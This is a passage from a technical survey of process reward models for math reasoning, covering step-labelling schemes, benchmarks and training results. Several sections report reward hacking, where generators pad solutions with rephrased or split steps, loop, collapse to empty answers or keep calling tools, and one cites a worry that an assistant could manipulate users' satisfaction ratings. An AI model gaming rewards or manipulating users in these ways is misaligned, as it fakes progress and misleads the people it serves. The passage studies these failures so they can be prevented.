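| 2. "4 × 3 = 12" | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.19 | correct | correct |
| 3. "12 is a third of 20" | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 | correct | incorrect |
| 4. "20 − 12 = 9" | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.11 | incorrect | incorrect |
| 5. "Ana gets 9 dollars back" | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | incorrect | incorrect |

With a ratio, the same drop counts as more serious on a hard problem. A fall from 0.90 to 0.85 gives a ratio of 0.94, while a fall from 0.10 to 0.05 gives 0.50.

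A step that changes nothing has a ratio of exactly 1, which makes ε = 1.0 a poor threshold. For step 1, the method would draw 64 rollouts, and the estimated success rate would fall below 0.80 about half the time by chance, so the label would be close to random. With ε = 0.8, the estimate would have to fall below 0.64, more than three standard deviations below 0.80, so step 1 almost always passes.

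Zhao and colleagues got their best results with a threshold (ε) of 0.8 on the ratio of success rates. Their PRM reached an average ProcessBench F1 of 75.2 with this threshold, 72.3 with a threshold of 1.0, and 73.2 with ordinary hard labels. Subtracting the success rates instead of dividing them gave scores between 74.1 and 74.3. Voting over eight judgements of each step raised the score to 80.5 with the 0.8 threshold and to 78.5 with hard labels.

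The gain over hard labels is modest, and somewhat overstated if the team chose 0.8 based on these same results. The gain probably comes from steps like step 4 rather than from unhelpful ones. With 64 rollouts, each with a 10% chance of repairing the error, hard labelling would almost certainly accept "20 − 12 = 9", while the ratio method rejects it.

The team also applies consensus filtering between a judge and the ratio labels. This discards about 51% of the data, and with it most of the information the ratio labels could give about usefulness. Suppose a correct step leads the completer to an unpromising approach and gets a ratio of 0.6. The ratio label is "incorrect", but a judge looking for errors should accept the step, so the filter discards the solution. The definition includes "beneficial", but few steps in the final data can have a negative label only because they don't help.

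### Measuring progress with a second model

Setlur and colleagues use the difference in success rates, the progress defined earlier, and add a further condition. A separate model, which they call the prover, should produce the rollouts, instead of the generator that the reward is meant to improve. Let π be the generator and μ the prover. A step's effective reward in their method is

$$R_t = V_t^{\pi} + \alpha\left(V_t^{\mu} - V_{t-1}^{\mu}\right)$$

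The first term is the generator's own chance of success after the step, and α sets the weight of progress under the prover.

If μ and π are the same model, this becomes (1 + α)V_t − αV_{t−1}. The value before the step, V_{t−1}, is already fixed when the generator chooses the step, so it doesn't affect the choice. The other term is V_t multiplied by a constant, so the progress term adds nothing to what outcome rewards already provide.

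The prover must also be of suitable strength. In the paper's example, the problem is to find x and y given 4x + 3y = 25 and 7x + 6y = 49. One candidate step is to eliminate y, and another is the false claim that the equations imply 10x + 9y = 25. A very capable prover recovers from the false claim and answers correctly after either step, while a very weak prover fails after either step. In both cases, the two steps show zero progress. A useful prover succeeds after the good step and fails after the bad one.

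The generator can serve as a stronger prover if it gets several attempts and the best one counts. When one attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. Suppose a step raises p from 0.10 to 0.30. Its progress is 0.20 for K = 1, 0.42 for K = 4, and only 0.001 for K = 64, because with 64 attempts the prover nearly always succeeds even without the step. A restatement that leaves p at 0.10 makes zero progress for every K. Setlur and colleagues recommend a K above 1 but not too large, and show that even a prover weaker than the generator can help.

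In their experiments, a generator trained with reinforcement learning on a strong prover's values learned to pad its output by doing nothing but rephrasing the question. A strong prover can solve the problem from a rephrased question, so the rephrasing has a value near 1 and earns nearly the maximum reward. Its progress is zero, so rewarding progress instead of value removes the incentive to rephrase.

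The paper reports that progress rewards worked better than values in both search and reinforcement learning. With Gemma 2 models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, search guided by progress was over 8% more accurate than using an ORM to choose among complete solutions with the same compute. Some of that advantage may come from searching step by step instead of choosing at the end. In reinforcement learning, adding progress to the outcome reward was about six times as sample-efficient as using the outcome reward alone.

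A drawback of progress labels is that they depend on the model as well as the step. Suppose a weak model often omits the multiplication in the pen problem, and the step "We need the cost of the pens and then the change" raises its success rate from 0.40 to 0.60. Step 1 then has a progress of +0.20. For a strong model that succeeds 99% of the time with or without this reminder, the same step has a progress of 0. Both measurements are correct, but step 1 can take only one of them as its label.

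Setlur and colleagues accept this dependence and try to choose a suitable prover. This is reasonable for improving a single generator, which may need a trivial step to reach the answer. It is awkward for a dataset that other people will reuse, because the labels depend on a prover they may not use. A prover that at first distinguishes the generator's good steps from its bad ones may also become unsuitable as the generator improves during training.

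### One label for correctness and one for value

Instead of choosing between the two ideas, one can keep both labels. Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*, trained a model called BiRM on a correctness label from the language model DeepSeek-V3 and a value label from eight rollouts. BiRM predicts the two separately and adds them when ranking partial solutions:

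$$f(s_t) = g(s_t) + \beta\, h(s_t)$$

Here g combines the correctness scores of the steps so far, h is the estimated chance of reaching the right answer, and β sets the balance between them. The idea comes from A*, a route-finding algorithm that adds the length of the path so far to an estimate of the length remaining.

Suppose a search must begin the pen problem either with step 1, which has a value of 0.80, or by going straight to "4 × 3 = 12", which has a value of 0.95. Both steps are correct, so a PRM that scores only correctness gives neither an advantage. With β = 1 and a perfect correctness score of 1, BiRM's sums are 1.80 and 1.95, so the search picks the multiplication. Ranking the two by progress would give the same result because they start from the same position.

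BiRM usually did better than a PRM trained on correctness alone. With models built on Qwen2.5-7B and 512 candidates per problem, BiRM picked a correct answer on 63.4% of MATH500 problems, compared with 58.4% for the PRM. On Gaokao2023, a set of Chinese exam problems outside the training data, BiRM scored 50.4% and the PRM 47.3%. With a budget of 100 samples, beam search, which keeps only the most promising partial solutions at each step, solved 62.5% of MATH500 problems using BiRM and 60.7% using the PRM.

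Soft value labels gave slightly better results on MATH500 than hard ones, 63.4% against 62.8%. Using the final answer's label as the value label for every step still gave 61.1%. Even a rough second signal about whether the solution will reach the right answer thus seems to help, but these tests measure only how often the final answer is right, not whether BiRM's solutions contain fewer unhelpful steps.

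### Can PRMs recognise redundancy?

Song, Su and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *PRMBENCH*. They had GPT-4o rewrite fully correct solutions from PRM800K to contain particular faults. Two of the nine categories concern unhelpful steps. *Redundancy* means steps that one could remove without affecting the solution, and *circular logic* means reasoning that loops back to an earlier step. Each category has 758 solutions. Volunteers checked a tenth of the whole benchmark and found over 92% of the modifications correct and reasonable.

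The score combines F1 for good steps with F1 for faulty ones, and random labels score 50.0 on the whole benchmark. For comparison, the table also includes results for steps that contradict established facts.

| Evaluator | Redundancy | Circular logic | Factual contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 80.2 | 81.7 | 84.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Thinking, prompted as a judge | 68.5 | 63.8 | 72.9 |
| GPT-4o, prompted as a judge | 57.0 | 62.4 | 72.0 |
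| ReasonEval-7B | 61.0 | 50.1 | 62.1 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 56.4 | 62.8 | 69.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 49.0 | 55.1 | 71.8 |
| Math-Shepherd's PRM | 44.0 | 50.3 | 49.4 |
| Average of all dedicated PRMs | 50.5 | 52.9 | 61.5 |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores don't describe current judges, but the scores do differ consistently between kinds of fault. Qwen's PRM is fairly good at finding false statements but no better than chance at finding redundant ones. This is expected, because its training labels counted true but redundant steps as good, while PRMBench counts them as faulty.

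ReasonEval-7B has the best redundancy score of the dedicated PRMs, at 61.0, compared with 44.0 for Math-Shepherd. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (2024), which introduced ReasonEval, points out that Math-Shepherd's two classes limit how well a model can assess redundancy, while PRM800K has three classes. The two scores fit that explanation. But the larger ReasonEval-34B scored only 54.8, and a Llemma model trained on PRM800K scored 49.3, so a neutral rating in the training data doesn't guarantee that a PRM can recognise redundancy.

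Best-of-N hides these differences, as it did in OpenAI's comparison of scoring rules. When Song and colleagues used seven PRMs to choose among eight solutions, average accuracy ranged only from 72.7% to 75.1%. The PRMs' ranking by accuracy was almost unrelated to their ranking on PRMBench. Math-Shepherd's PRM came second, although it was the weakest of the seven on PRMBench.

### Does rewarding correct steps lead to padding?

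If every true step earns a reward, a generator under reinforcement learning could collect more by writing more true steps. Whether that pays depends on how the training combines the step scores. Take a solution with two substantive steps that score 0.95 and 0.60, and add eight empty but correct steps that score 0.99 each:

| Combined by | Without padding | With padding |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.55 | 9.47 |
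| Average | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Product | 0.57 | 0.53 |

Padding pays under the sum and the average, makes no difference under the minimum, and slightly lowers the product.

*ScalePRM* (2025) reports the outcome predicted in the second row. In one experiment, the reward gave 40% weight to the average step score and 60% to a verdict on the whole solution. During training, the generator split simple operations into more and more small steps, which raised the share of "correct" steps. Both the reward and the number of steps rose steadily.

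*Stop Summation* (2025) reports a slightly different problem with summing step rewards. Steps that only deliberated received much higher rewards than others, so the generator produced more of them and fewer steps that worked on the solution. The paper argues for using the minimum step reward instead of the sum. It also found that another way of computing the reward penalised solutions with many steps, which led the generator to put everything into one step.

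Gadetsky and colleagues likewise found the opposite of padding. A generator they trained against a PRM with supervised labels collapsed after about 30 iterations and began to return empty or extremely short responses. In another run, it no longer gave these responses but wrote the full solution as a single long step. Training pushes a generator towards whatever the reward favours, which is not always extra correct steps.

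In *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025), training against an ordinary PRM and against a variant called PQM quickly raised the reward, but the output became repetitive and accuracy fell. This supports the concern about rewarding correct steps that don't help, but it doesn't isolate the cause, because the PRM may also have given high scores to false statements. A direct test would train the same generator twice with the same PRM, counting neutral steps as good in one run and as bad in the other.

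Some developers explicitly penalise solutions that loop without making progress. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes generators that repeat early steps known to earn partial credit. Its reward function subtracts 0.3 when a solution loops without reaching the exact answer, reducing a score of 0.5 to 0.2.

*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) uses process rewards only early in training. Its video-editing model earned them for behaviour such as inspecting the footage and reflecting. When these rewards had a fixed weight, the model kept calling tools to gather evidence and often stopped before committing to a result. After update 30, its process reward kept rising while its outcome reward fell. Reducing the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 prevented this, and the model then averaged 0.568 on three types of task,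 compared with 0.559 when trained on outcomes alone.

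## How is a wrong step labelled when the answer still comes out right?

A solution can contain a false step and still end on the right answer. In the pen problem, the solution could have included the false statement "12 is a third of 20" and still reached the correct answer of 8 dollars if the other steps had been sound. An annotator who checks each statement should reject such a step, but a program that only compares final answers will usually accept it.

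### Five kinds of harmless error

Here are five ways to reach 8 dollars with a faulty step:

- The solution remarks that 12 is a third of 20 and never uses this.
- It writes "4 × 3 = 12 pens", meaning 12 dollars, and carries on correctly.
- It writes "4 × 3 = 13" and then "20 − 13 = 8", so that two errors cancel.
- It argues that there are 4 pens and twice 4 is 8, so Ana gets 8 dollars back. The result is true but the argument is invalid.
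- It writes "20 − 12 = 9", then "Wait, that should be 8", and so repairs the error.

Uesato and colleagues print five GSM8K solutions, picked at random from those in which a model reached the right answer but an annotator found a mistake. In one, Sam wants to sell 120 crates of bread and sells 20, 15, 12 and 18. These add up to 65, but the model uses 55 and computes 120 − 55 = 65. It then treats this 65 as the number of crates sold instead of the shortfall, and subtracts it from 120 to get 55, the correct shortfall. In another, about a classroom with 30 boys, the model writes several times that there are 3 boys, then returns to 30 without comment when it adds up the children.

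The table gives the label of the wrong step itself, or of the first wrong step when two errors cancel out. The judge column assumes that the judge detects the error.

| Wrong step | DeepMind | PRM800K | Judge of validity | Hard rollout label | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unused false remark | incorrect | −1 | incorrect | correct | near zero |
| Slip in wording | depends on the annotator | −1, unless excused as a nitpick | depends on the judge | correct | near zero |
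| First cancelling error | incorrect | −1 | incorrect | depends on the completer | strongly negative |
| Invalid argument, true result | probably incorrect | −1 | incorrect | correct | positive |
| Error repaired later | incorrect | −1 | incorrect | depends on the completer | strongly negative |

*FreePRM* copies the final answer's label to every step, so when the answer is right it would label every step correct, including the wrong one. *SCAN* would do the same on problems that its completer usually solves, because it accepts solutions with the right answer to those problems without running rollouts.

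Progress can score the second of the two cancelling errors much higher than a correct step. Suppose the completer recovers from "4 × 3 = 13" one time in ten, so the value falls from 0.80 to 0.10. Once the solution also contains "20 − 13 = 8", the completer only has to report the 8, and the value might rise to 0.95. The false subtraction then has a progress of +0.85, compared with +0.15 for the correct multiplication in the original solution. The two errors together raise the value by only 0.15, but a PRM trained on progress labels would learn that the second is an excellent step.

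### What human annotators may forgive

OpenAI's labellers had to rate a step Bad if it contained anything false, even if most of it was right. Taken literally, this rule would make "4 × 3 = 12 pens" Bad. But the instructions also include a section with examples, headed "Focus on substance, not nitpicks", so OpenAI evidently didn't want labellers to reject every imperfection.

The two pieces of advice are compatible for a slip in wording. Any reader will take "pens" to mean "dollars", so a labeller can reasonably decide that the step contains no error of substance. The unused remark that "12 is a third of 20" is harder to excuse, because it is false mathematics, not loose wording. A labeller who took "substance" to mean whatever affects the answer might still let it pass. But Lightman and colleagues require a step to be correct before it can be neutral or positive, and they make no exception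 for errors without consequences. The −1 in the table is therefore the better reading.

DeepMind's definition of a "major mistake" includes any step that expresses incorrect information, however trivial, although the term seems to allow annotators to ignore minor mistakes. At least some annotators were very strict. In another of the five printed solutions, Carl buys 60 cookies at 10 cents each, and the model correctly writes that he spent 6 dollars, but an annotator marked this line as the first mistake. Its only visible fault is in the model's call to a calculator, where the price appears as 0.1000000000000002.

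Uesato and colleagues discuss a less trivial example in their main text. Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. The task is to find how many masks he uses every 2 days. The model correctly calculates that he uses 6 masks a day. It then writes that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day", that there are "2 days in a day", and that 6 × 2 = 12. The multiplication and the answer are correct, but of the two statements that should justify them, the first is meaningless and the second is false.

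The team counted the step as a reasoning error because its words, taken in their ordinary sense, give no valid reason to multiply by 2. One could defend the step as a clumsy way of saying that the question covers two days. The team calls the example "lemon-picked", meaning chosen for being especially bad.

The error count depends heavily on how strict annotators are. Two people checked the reasoning in solutions with right answers from the model that wrote the face-mask solution. The share counted as flawed was 7.9% if both had to find an error and 31.7% if one was enough. Uesato and colleagues explain that solutions with wrong answers often contain a clear-cut mistake, while errors in solutions with right answers can be more subtle.

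### Why rollouts accept a false remark

After the false remark "12 is a third of 20", the pen problem has an assumed value of 0.90. The probability that all eight rollouts fail is 0.1⁸, or one in a hundred million, so the step is practically certain to get a positive hard label. Unlike the sampling noise described earlier, this error would remain with more rollouts, because the completer can solve the problem despite the false remark.

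An error can be harmless even if the solution uses it. In the PRM800K record that OpenAI prints in full, the problem is to find the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. A solver counts how many times each prime divides the two numbers and takes the smaller count. The prime 2 divides 200,000 six times and 20! eighteen times. If a solution miscounts and finds only seventeen twos in 20!, the smaller count is still six and the answer is still 40,000. Every rollout could use the wrong count and still reach the right answer, though a human labeller should give the miscount a −1.

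When an invalid argument reaches a true result, the completer may have almost nothing left to do. The solution has already reached 12 by the end of the garbled sentence about face masks, so each rollout only needs to repeat that number.

### Completers that repair errors

For repaired errors, however, the label depends on how often the completer corrects the mistake. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) argues that this self-correction inflates rollout labels. The study used seven completers from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and compared hard labels from eight rollouts per step with human labels on part of the PRM800K test set. It then repeated the comparison after correcting the rollout labels for repairs. The table shows results for five of the completers, with a 7-billion-parameter judge making the corrections.

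| Completer | Accuracy, raw | Accuracy, corrected | F1, raw | F1, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 65.5 | 66.9 | 69.8 | 73.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 66.5 | 69.3 | 67.1 | 72.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 61.0 | 68.2 | 52.1 | 68.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 61.0 | 67.8 | 55.1 | 68.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 63.1 | 66.7 | 54.9 | 68.0 |

The smallest completer produced raw labels with the highest F1, and the three general-purpose models did much worse. In the small manual check in *Math-Shepherd*, by contrast, larger completers gave better labels. The raw figures alone don't prove that repairs caused the lower scores, since the models differ in training as well as size.

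To correct the labels, a judge looks for rollouts that succeed by revising the step being labelled, as in the earlier "Wait, that should be 8" example. Each of these rollouts counts as a failure for that step. If one of them was the only success among eight, the hard label changes from 1 to 0.

With hard labels, though, a single missed repair is enough to give the wrong step a positive label. Suppose the judge catches four out of five repairs. If the completer repairs the subtraction in 10% of rollouts, the judge misses a repair in 2% of them. With eight rollouts, the chance of a positive label then falls from 57% to 15%. If a stronger completer repairs the subtraction in 60% of rollouts, the judge misses a repair in 12% of them, and the wrong step still gets a positive label 64% of the time.

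In the study, F1 rose most for the completers whose labels had been worst, by 16.4 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and only 3.3 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. This is better evidence for the paper's explanation, because removing repairs should help most where repairs caused the most labelling errors. But even with a larger judge, the best accuracy was only 71.0%. Some of the remaining disagreement comes from the human labels, since OpenAI's labellers also gave −1 to true steps that were hard to verify. And because PRM800K consists mostly of solutions with wrong answers, the comparison is weak evidence about errors that are harmless in the original solution.

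The study then trained PRMs on 128,000 solutions with about a million labelled steps. Correcting the labels raised the average ProcessBench F1 from 30.4 to 44.3, almost entirely because the PRM found more errors. On GSM8K, it located the first error in 55.6% of flawed solutions, up from 33.2%, while the share of error-free solutions it accepted rose only from 92.7% to 94.5%. This pattern is expected, since the correction can only turn positive labels into negative ones.

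To deal with the remaining noise, the trained PRM scores its own training steps. If its score r differs from a step's current label y by more than a threshold δ, the score replaces the label:

$$y_{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } |r-y| > \delta \\ y & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A new round of training follows, and the process repeats with δ at 0.3, then 0.2, then 0.1. A step labelled 1 that the PRM scores at 0.35 gets the label 0.35 in the first round. A step labelled 1 that scores 0.85 in every round keeps its label until the third round. After three rounds, F1 reached 57.4.

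One of the paper's examples asks for the sum of the smallest and largest prime factors of 10,101. The solution factors the number into 3 × 7 × 481 and treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. The solution ends with the wrong answer, 484, but a completer that factors 481 can still reach the correct answer, 3 + 37 = 40. The PRM trained on raw rollout labels scored the false step 88.9 out of 100. The score fell to 42.6 with corrected labels and to 35.8 after the three rounds.

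Relabelling by the PRM's own scores fails when the PRM already scores a false remark as correct, because the score agrees with the positive label and the label stays.

The improvement in choosing answers was smaller. In best-of-8 selection among solutions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, accuracy rose from 71.5% with raw labels to 74.7% with corrected ones and 75.9% after the three rounds, while majority voting reached 75.8%. The paper lists MATH-500, normally a test set, as a source of training problems, so its scores on MATH may be somewhat inflated.

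### How often do right answers hide wrong steps?

Uesato and colleagues measured this on GSM8K as the "trace error rate", the share of right-answer solutions with at least one incorrect step. A model trained to imitate human-written solutions had a rate of 11.4% when majority voting chose the answer. Another model, trained on its own solutions after keeping only those that reached the right answer, had a rate of 19.8%. The two models' final answers were wrong almost equally often (22.3% and 23.5%), so comparing answers alone would have missed most of the difference in reasoning. The disagreement between annotators suggests that the trace error rates are noisy.

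The trace error rate fell to 3.5% when the PRM chose among 96 solutions from the imitation model, and to 4.4% when the ORM chose. The ORM's result is surprising because its training labels mark every step of a right-answer solution as correct. Uesato and colleagues found that the ORM's predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with labels based on the final answer only 77%. They suspect that a model learns to recognise a valid step more easily than it learns to work out the answer. The ORM may therefore give a low score to a harmless error that its training label marked as correct.

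They caution that this may not hold outside mathematics, where false steps can more easily lead to the desired result. It may also hold less well for harder mathematics. Zhang and colleagues sampled eight solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and checked a random selection of those with right answers by hand. A substantial share contained errors, and the share increased with difficulty, from GSM8K's grade-school problems to Omni-MATH's Olympiad-level ones. On harder problems, labelling by final answer therefore marks more false steps as correct, and a model trained on those labels is less likely to learn that the steps are wrong.

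### Which PRMs catch the error?

ProcessBench includes 521 solutions that contain at least one wrong step but reach the right answer. Zhang and colleagues tested how often PRMs located the first error in these solutions. Three of the PRMs were trained from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on different data. In each cell below, the first figure is the percentage of all flawed solutions in which the PRM located the first error, and the second is the same percentage for flawed solutions with right answers.

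| Training labels | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd's rollout labels | 18.9 / 9.6 | 7.4 / 4.3 | 4.0 / 1.2 |
| PRM800K's human labels | 48.0 / 50.0 | 35.7 / 31.7 | 29.8 / 28.2 |
| Consensus-filtered labels | 68.0 / 68.1 | 55.7 / 48.4 | 55.2 / 56.0 |

Zhang and colleagues report average detection rates of 3.8%, 38.2% and 53.9% on solutions with right answers. These averages weight ProcessBench's four parts equally, although GSM8K contributes only 7 of the 521 cases. Weighting every case equally gives about 3.6%, 33.4% and 55.7%, so the order doesn't change.

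The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels was at most about half as good at locating errors when the final answer was right as when it was wrong. This is consistent with its training labels, which usually marked steps with such errors as correct. The PRM also missed most errors of every kind on these problems, so its failure to flag errors that don't change the answer is only part of its weakness.

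A right final answer made little difference to the PRM trained on human labels, even though OpenAI's selection rule excluded most solutions with right answers from PRM800K. The consensus-filtered PRM behaved similarly. Both had presumably learned what errors look like from solutions with wrong answers.

Zhang and colleagues' 72-billion-parameter PRM, also trained on consensus-filtered labels, located 58.1% of these errors on average. No PRM from another developer averaged as much as 30%. The team also found that four of the PRMs, including Math-Shepherd's own, gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions. When solutions are ranked by their lowest step score, the ranking from such a PRM often depends on the final answer, and an earlier wrong step has no effect on it.

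### Should a label forgive a harmless error?

When only the final answer matters, strict labels can cause failures that forgiving labels avoid. Suppose one candidate solution contains a false remark but reaches the right answer, and another has no obvious flaw but reaches a wrong answer. A PRM that scores the remark at 0.1 will probably rank the second solution higher, and best-of-N will count this as a failure even if the remark deserved its low score.

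The evidence that tolerating flawed solutions improves best-of-N scores is weak, though. Zhang and colleagues found that in best-of-8, a PRM trained on their own rollout labels averaged 65.9%, one trained on a judge's labels 65.3%, and one trained on PRM800K 64.9%. The order was reversed when the PRMs had to detect errors in solutions with correct answers. The researchers conclude that tolerance of flawed solutions inflates best-of-N scores. But the three scores span only one percentage point, and the consensus-filtered PRM scored 67.6%, higher than all three, even though it caught over half of the errors in correct-answer solutions, so a strict PRM can also be good at selecting correct answers.

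An experiment by Lightman and colleagues even suggests that strict labels help reward models find right answers. They trained small reward models to judge whole solutions. Some were trained on labels based only on the final answer, and others on labels from OpenAI's large PRM, which can reject a right-answer solution for bad reasoning. The second group was noticeably better at selecting solutions with right answers. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to better labels for right-answer solutions with incorrect reasoning. They add that such solutions are arguably more common in MATH than in other settings, so the benefit may be smaller elsewhere.

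A plausible reason for labelling such a step wrong is that bad reasoning that gives the right answer on one problem will usually fail on others. Someone who doubles the number of pens to get the change will be right when four pens cost 3 dollars each, but wrong at almost any other price. A reward model that learns to approve this argument will also approve it on problems where it fails. This explanation fits invalid arguments and cancelling errors better than false remarks that the solution never uses, which would be just as harmless in other problems.

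If the labels count a wrong step as correct when the answer can still come out right, the method of combining step scores can take this into account. Zhang and colleagues found that PRMs trained on rollout labels chose answers better when the answers were ranked by the last step's score alone, while the product and the minimum of the step scores worked better for PRMs trained on human and judge labels. The last step's value already reflects everything that could still affect the answer, so a harmless error does not affect the ranking. They note that this departs from the original purpose of a PRM.

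When the reasoning itself matters, a wrong step should be labelled wrong even if the final answer is right. Uesato and colleagues give the example of teaching, where a student needs correct steps and not just a correct answer. A program with the reference answers can easily remove solutions that end wrongly, but it can't remove one like the face-mask solution, which reaches the right answer despite a wrong step, so a step checker is most needed for these errors. Uesato and colleagues also warn about tasks where bad behaviour improves the measured result. An assistant might manipulate its users into reporting greater satisfaction, and labelling steps as correct whenever they lead to a good outcome would reward that manipulation.

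Errors that the solver later corrects are the hardest to label. "20 − 12 = 9" is false and should get a negative label, but a solver who notices the mistake and corrects it has done something useful. If a solution's score is the minimum or product of its step scores, the correction can't offset the error's low score, and the solution may rank below a wrong one whose mistake the PRM scored highly.

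## What label do the steps after the first error get?

A solver who writes "20 − 12 = 9" may then use the 9, make an unrelated mistake, or correct the error. A scheme that records only the position of the first error labels all three continuations the same way.

Step 5 of the pen problem, "Ana gets 9 dollars back", shows the difficulty. It follows validly from step 4, which is false. There are four common ways to treat such a step:

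| Convention | Step 4, "20 − 12 = 9" | Step 5, "Ana gets 9 dollars back" |
|---|---|---|
| Mark everything after the first error wrong (DeepMind) | incorrect | incorrect |
| Stop labelling at the first error (OpenAI, phase 2) | no label | no label |
| Drop all steps after the first negative rollout label (Qwen) | incorrect, if all eight rollouts fail | dropped, if step 4 is incorrect |
| Judge each step given the ones before it | incorrect | correct |

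The first two conventions put the first error in the same place but produce different training data. OpenAI's sixteen-step solution to the 20! problem, which goes wrong at step 3, would get fourteen "incorrect" labels under DeepMind's rule but gets only one under OpenAI's. A PRM trained on DeepMind's labels learns to keep its score low after an error. A PRM trained on OpenAI's labels sees almost no steps that follow an error, so its scores for those steps depend on what it learned from other steps.

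*Linking Process to Outcome* treats a score that stays low after the first error as correct. Its model estimates the probability that each step is the first error, then multiplies the probabilities that no error has yet occurred, so the score can never rise. In two case studies, this model's reward dropped at the first error and stayed low, while another model sometimes gave high rewards after a fatal error.

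### Reasons for stopping at the first error

Lightman and colleagues stopped labelling at the first mistake partly to make the comparison with ORMs fair. For a correct solution, step labels and an outcome label both show that every step is right. For an incorrect one, both show that a mistake exists, and the step labels also show where the first one is. Labels on later steps would have given the PRM a further advantage. Stopping there also kept the human effort similar for the two kinds of label, because when the answer is hard to check, a person judging whether a solution is correct has to look for the first mistake anyway.

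Later labels could still be useful to a PRM despite both reasons. The first reason matters only to people who want to make the same comparison. The cost argument depends on one mistake deciding the whole solution. If the solver later corrects the mistake, a labeller who has stopped reading can't tell whether the final argument is sound.

Other researchers doubt that the later labels would mean much. Gadetsky and colleagues label only the first error because the correctness of a step "may become ambiguous" after it. Zhang and colleagues removed the later steps, arguing that their validity no longer matters and that keeping them might confuse the model. Instructions that specify local or prefix correctness remove the ambiguity, but two datasets may use different definitions and give step 5 opposite labels.

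### What the data then lack

If labelling stops at the first error, any later, independent error goes unlabelled. In the pen problem, OpenAI's labeller stops at the false aside about a third of 20 and never labels the subtraction that makes the answer wrong.

It also leaves out steps where a solution recovers from its error. Uesato and colleagues kept these steps but labeled every step after the first major mistake "incorrect", even one that gives the right final answer.

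Discarding the steps after the first error matters more for reasoning models, which write long solutions and often reconsider earlier steps. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) counted the steps in long solutions and the uses of words such as "rethink" and "reconsider". Solutions to GSM8K problems averaged 6.9 steps and 2.5 such words. Those to problems from AIME 2024, a difficult American competition, averaged 25.8 steps and 12.0 such words. If the first error in a 26-step solution is at step 5, first-error labelling discards 21 steps.

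The team also tested existing PRMs on two sets of solutions with right answers, one without errors and one with errors that the solver corrected. Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM accepted 98% of the first set and 88% of the second. Skywork's PRM accepted 93% and 59%, and Math-Shepherd's accepted 79% and 27%. The test counts every rejection as a mistake, but under strict prefix correctness a solution with a corrected error is still flawed. Some of the drop therefore reflects a different definition of "correct" rather than inaccurate scoring.

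### Errors that spread and errors that end

Yang and colleagues label every step of a long solution, using two rules for steps that follow an error. Under *error propagation*, a step that builds on the error is labeled incorrect. Under *error cessation*, a step that corrects the error or starts a new, sound approach is labeled correct, so a solution's labels can change from incorrect back to correct.

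One of their examples asks which of five runners had the second-highest average speed. Briana ran 4 units of distance in 2.5 units of time, so her speed was 1.6, but the solution first divides time by distance and gets 0.625.

| Steps | What the solution does | Yang and colleagues | DeepMind's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Sets up the problem | correct | correct |
| 5 | Gives Briana's speed as 0.625 | incorrect | incorrect |
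| 6–7 | Ranks the runners using 0.625 | incorrect | incorrect |
| 8 | Rechecks the speeds and gets 0.625 again | incorrect | incorrect |
| 9 | Notices the mistake, gets 1.6 and corrects the ranking | correct | incorrect |
| 10–11 | Confirms the ranking and answers "Briana" | correct | incorrect |

Step 8 shows that a check of the work gets no credit if it repeats the error. OpenAI's phase 2 labellers would have stopped at step 5 and labelled neither the failed check nor the successful one.

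OpenAI's reasoning model o1 assigned the labels. It received the reference answer, the two rules, and a third rule that the last step should be labeled by whether its answer matches the reference. Human reviewers accepted both the label and the explanation for 96.3% of steps in a sample of its work, compared with 72.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 66.8% for GPT-4o. The reviewers could see the model's explanations, which may have made them more likely to agree.

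The prompt's wording can be too strict after a harmless error. The paper defines propagation as building on an earlier error, but the prompt has the judge reject any later step that neither corrects the error nor introduces a new idea. Suppose the pen solution continues from the false aside with "20 − 12 = 8". This step doesn't use the aside, so the paper's definition gives no reason to reject it, but a judge that followed the prompt literally might.

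### Do the extra labels help?

The team trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on 1.7 million labelled samples. When it chose among 64 long solutions per problem, it picked a correct answer on 81.6% of MATH500 problems, compared with 77.8% for the next-best PRM. On AIME 2024 it tied with Math-Shepherd's PRM at 26.7%, or 8 of 30 problems. Its F1 for individual steps was 82.8, compared with 76.8 for Qwen's PRM. However, the test labels came from o1 and from human annotators working with the new rules, which favours a PRM trained on those rules.

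These comparisons also mix the effect of the labels with that of the solutions. The other PRMs were trained mostly on short solutions, which Yang and colleagues consider one of the main reasons they did worse. A better test keeps the source of the solutions fixed and drops the labels after the first error. The team ran this test twice, once with the same solutions and once with extra solutions to make up for the lost labels. The table shows the percentage of problems on which each PRM picked a correct answer.

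| Test | Cut at first error | Cut, with extra solutions | All steps labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, 8 candidates | 76.4 | 77.0 | 78.6 |
| MATH500, 16 candidates | 77.4 | 78.8 | 77.6 |
| MATH500, 32 candidates | 77.6 | 79.2 | 78.6 |
| MATH500, 64 candidates | 78.0 | 79.2 | 79.2 |
| AIME 2024, 64 candidates | 20.0 | 16.7 | 23.3 |

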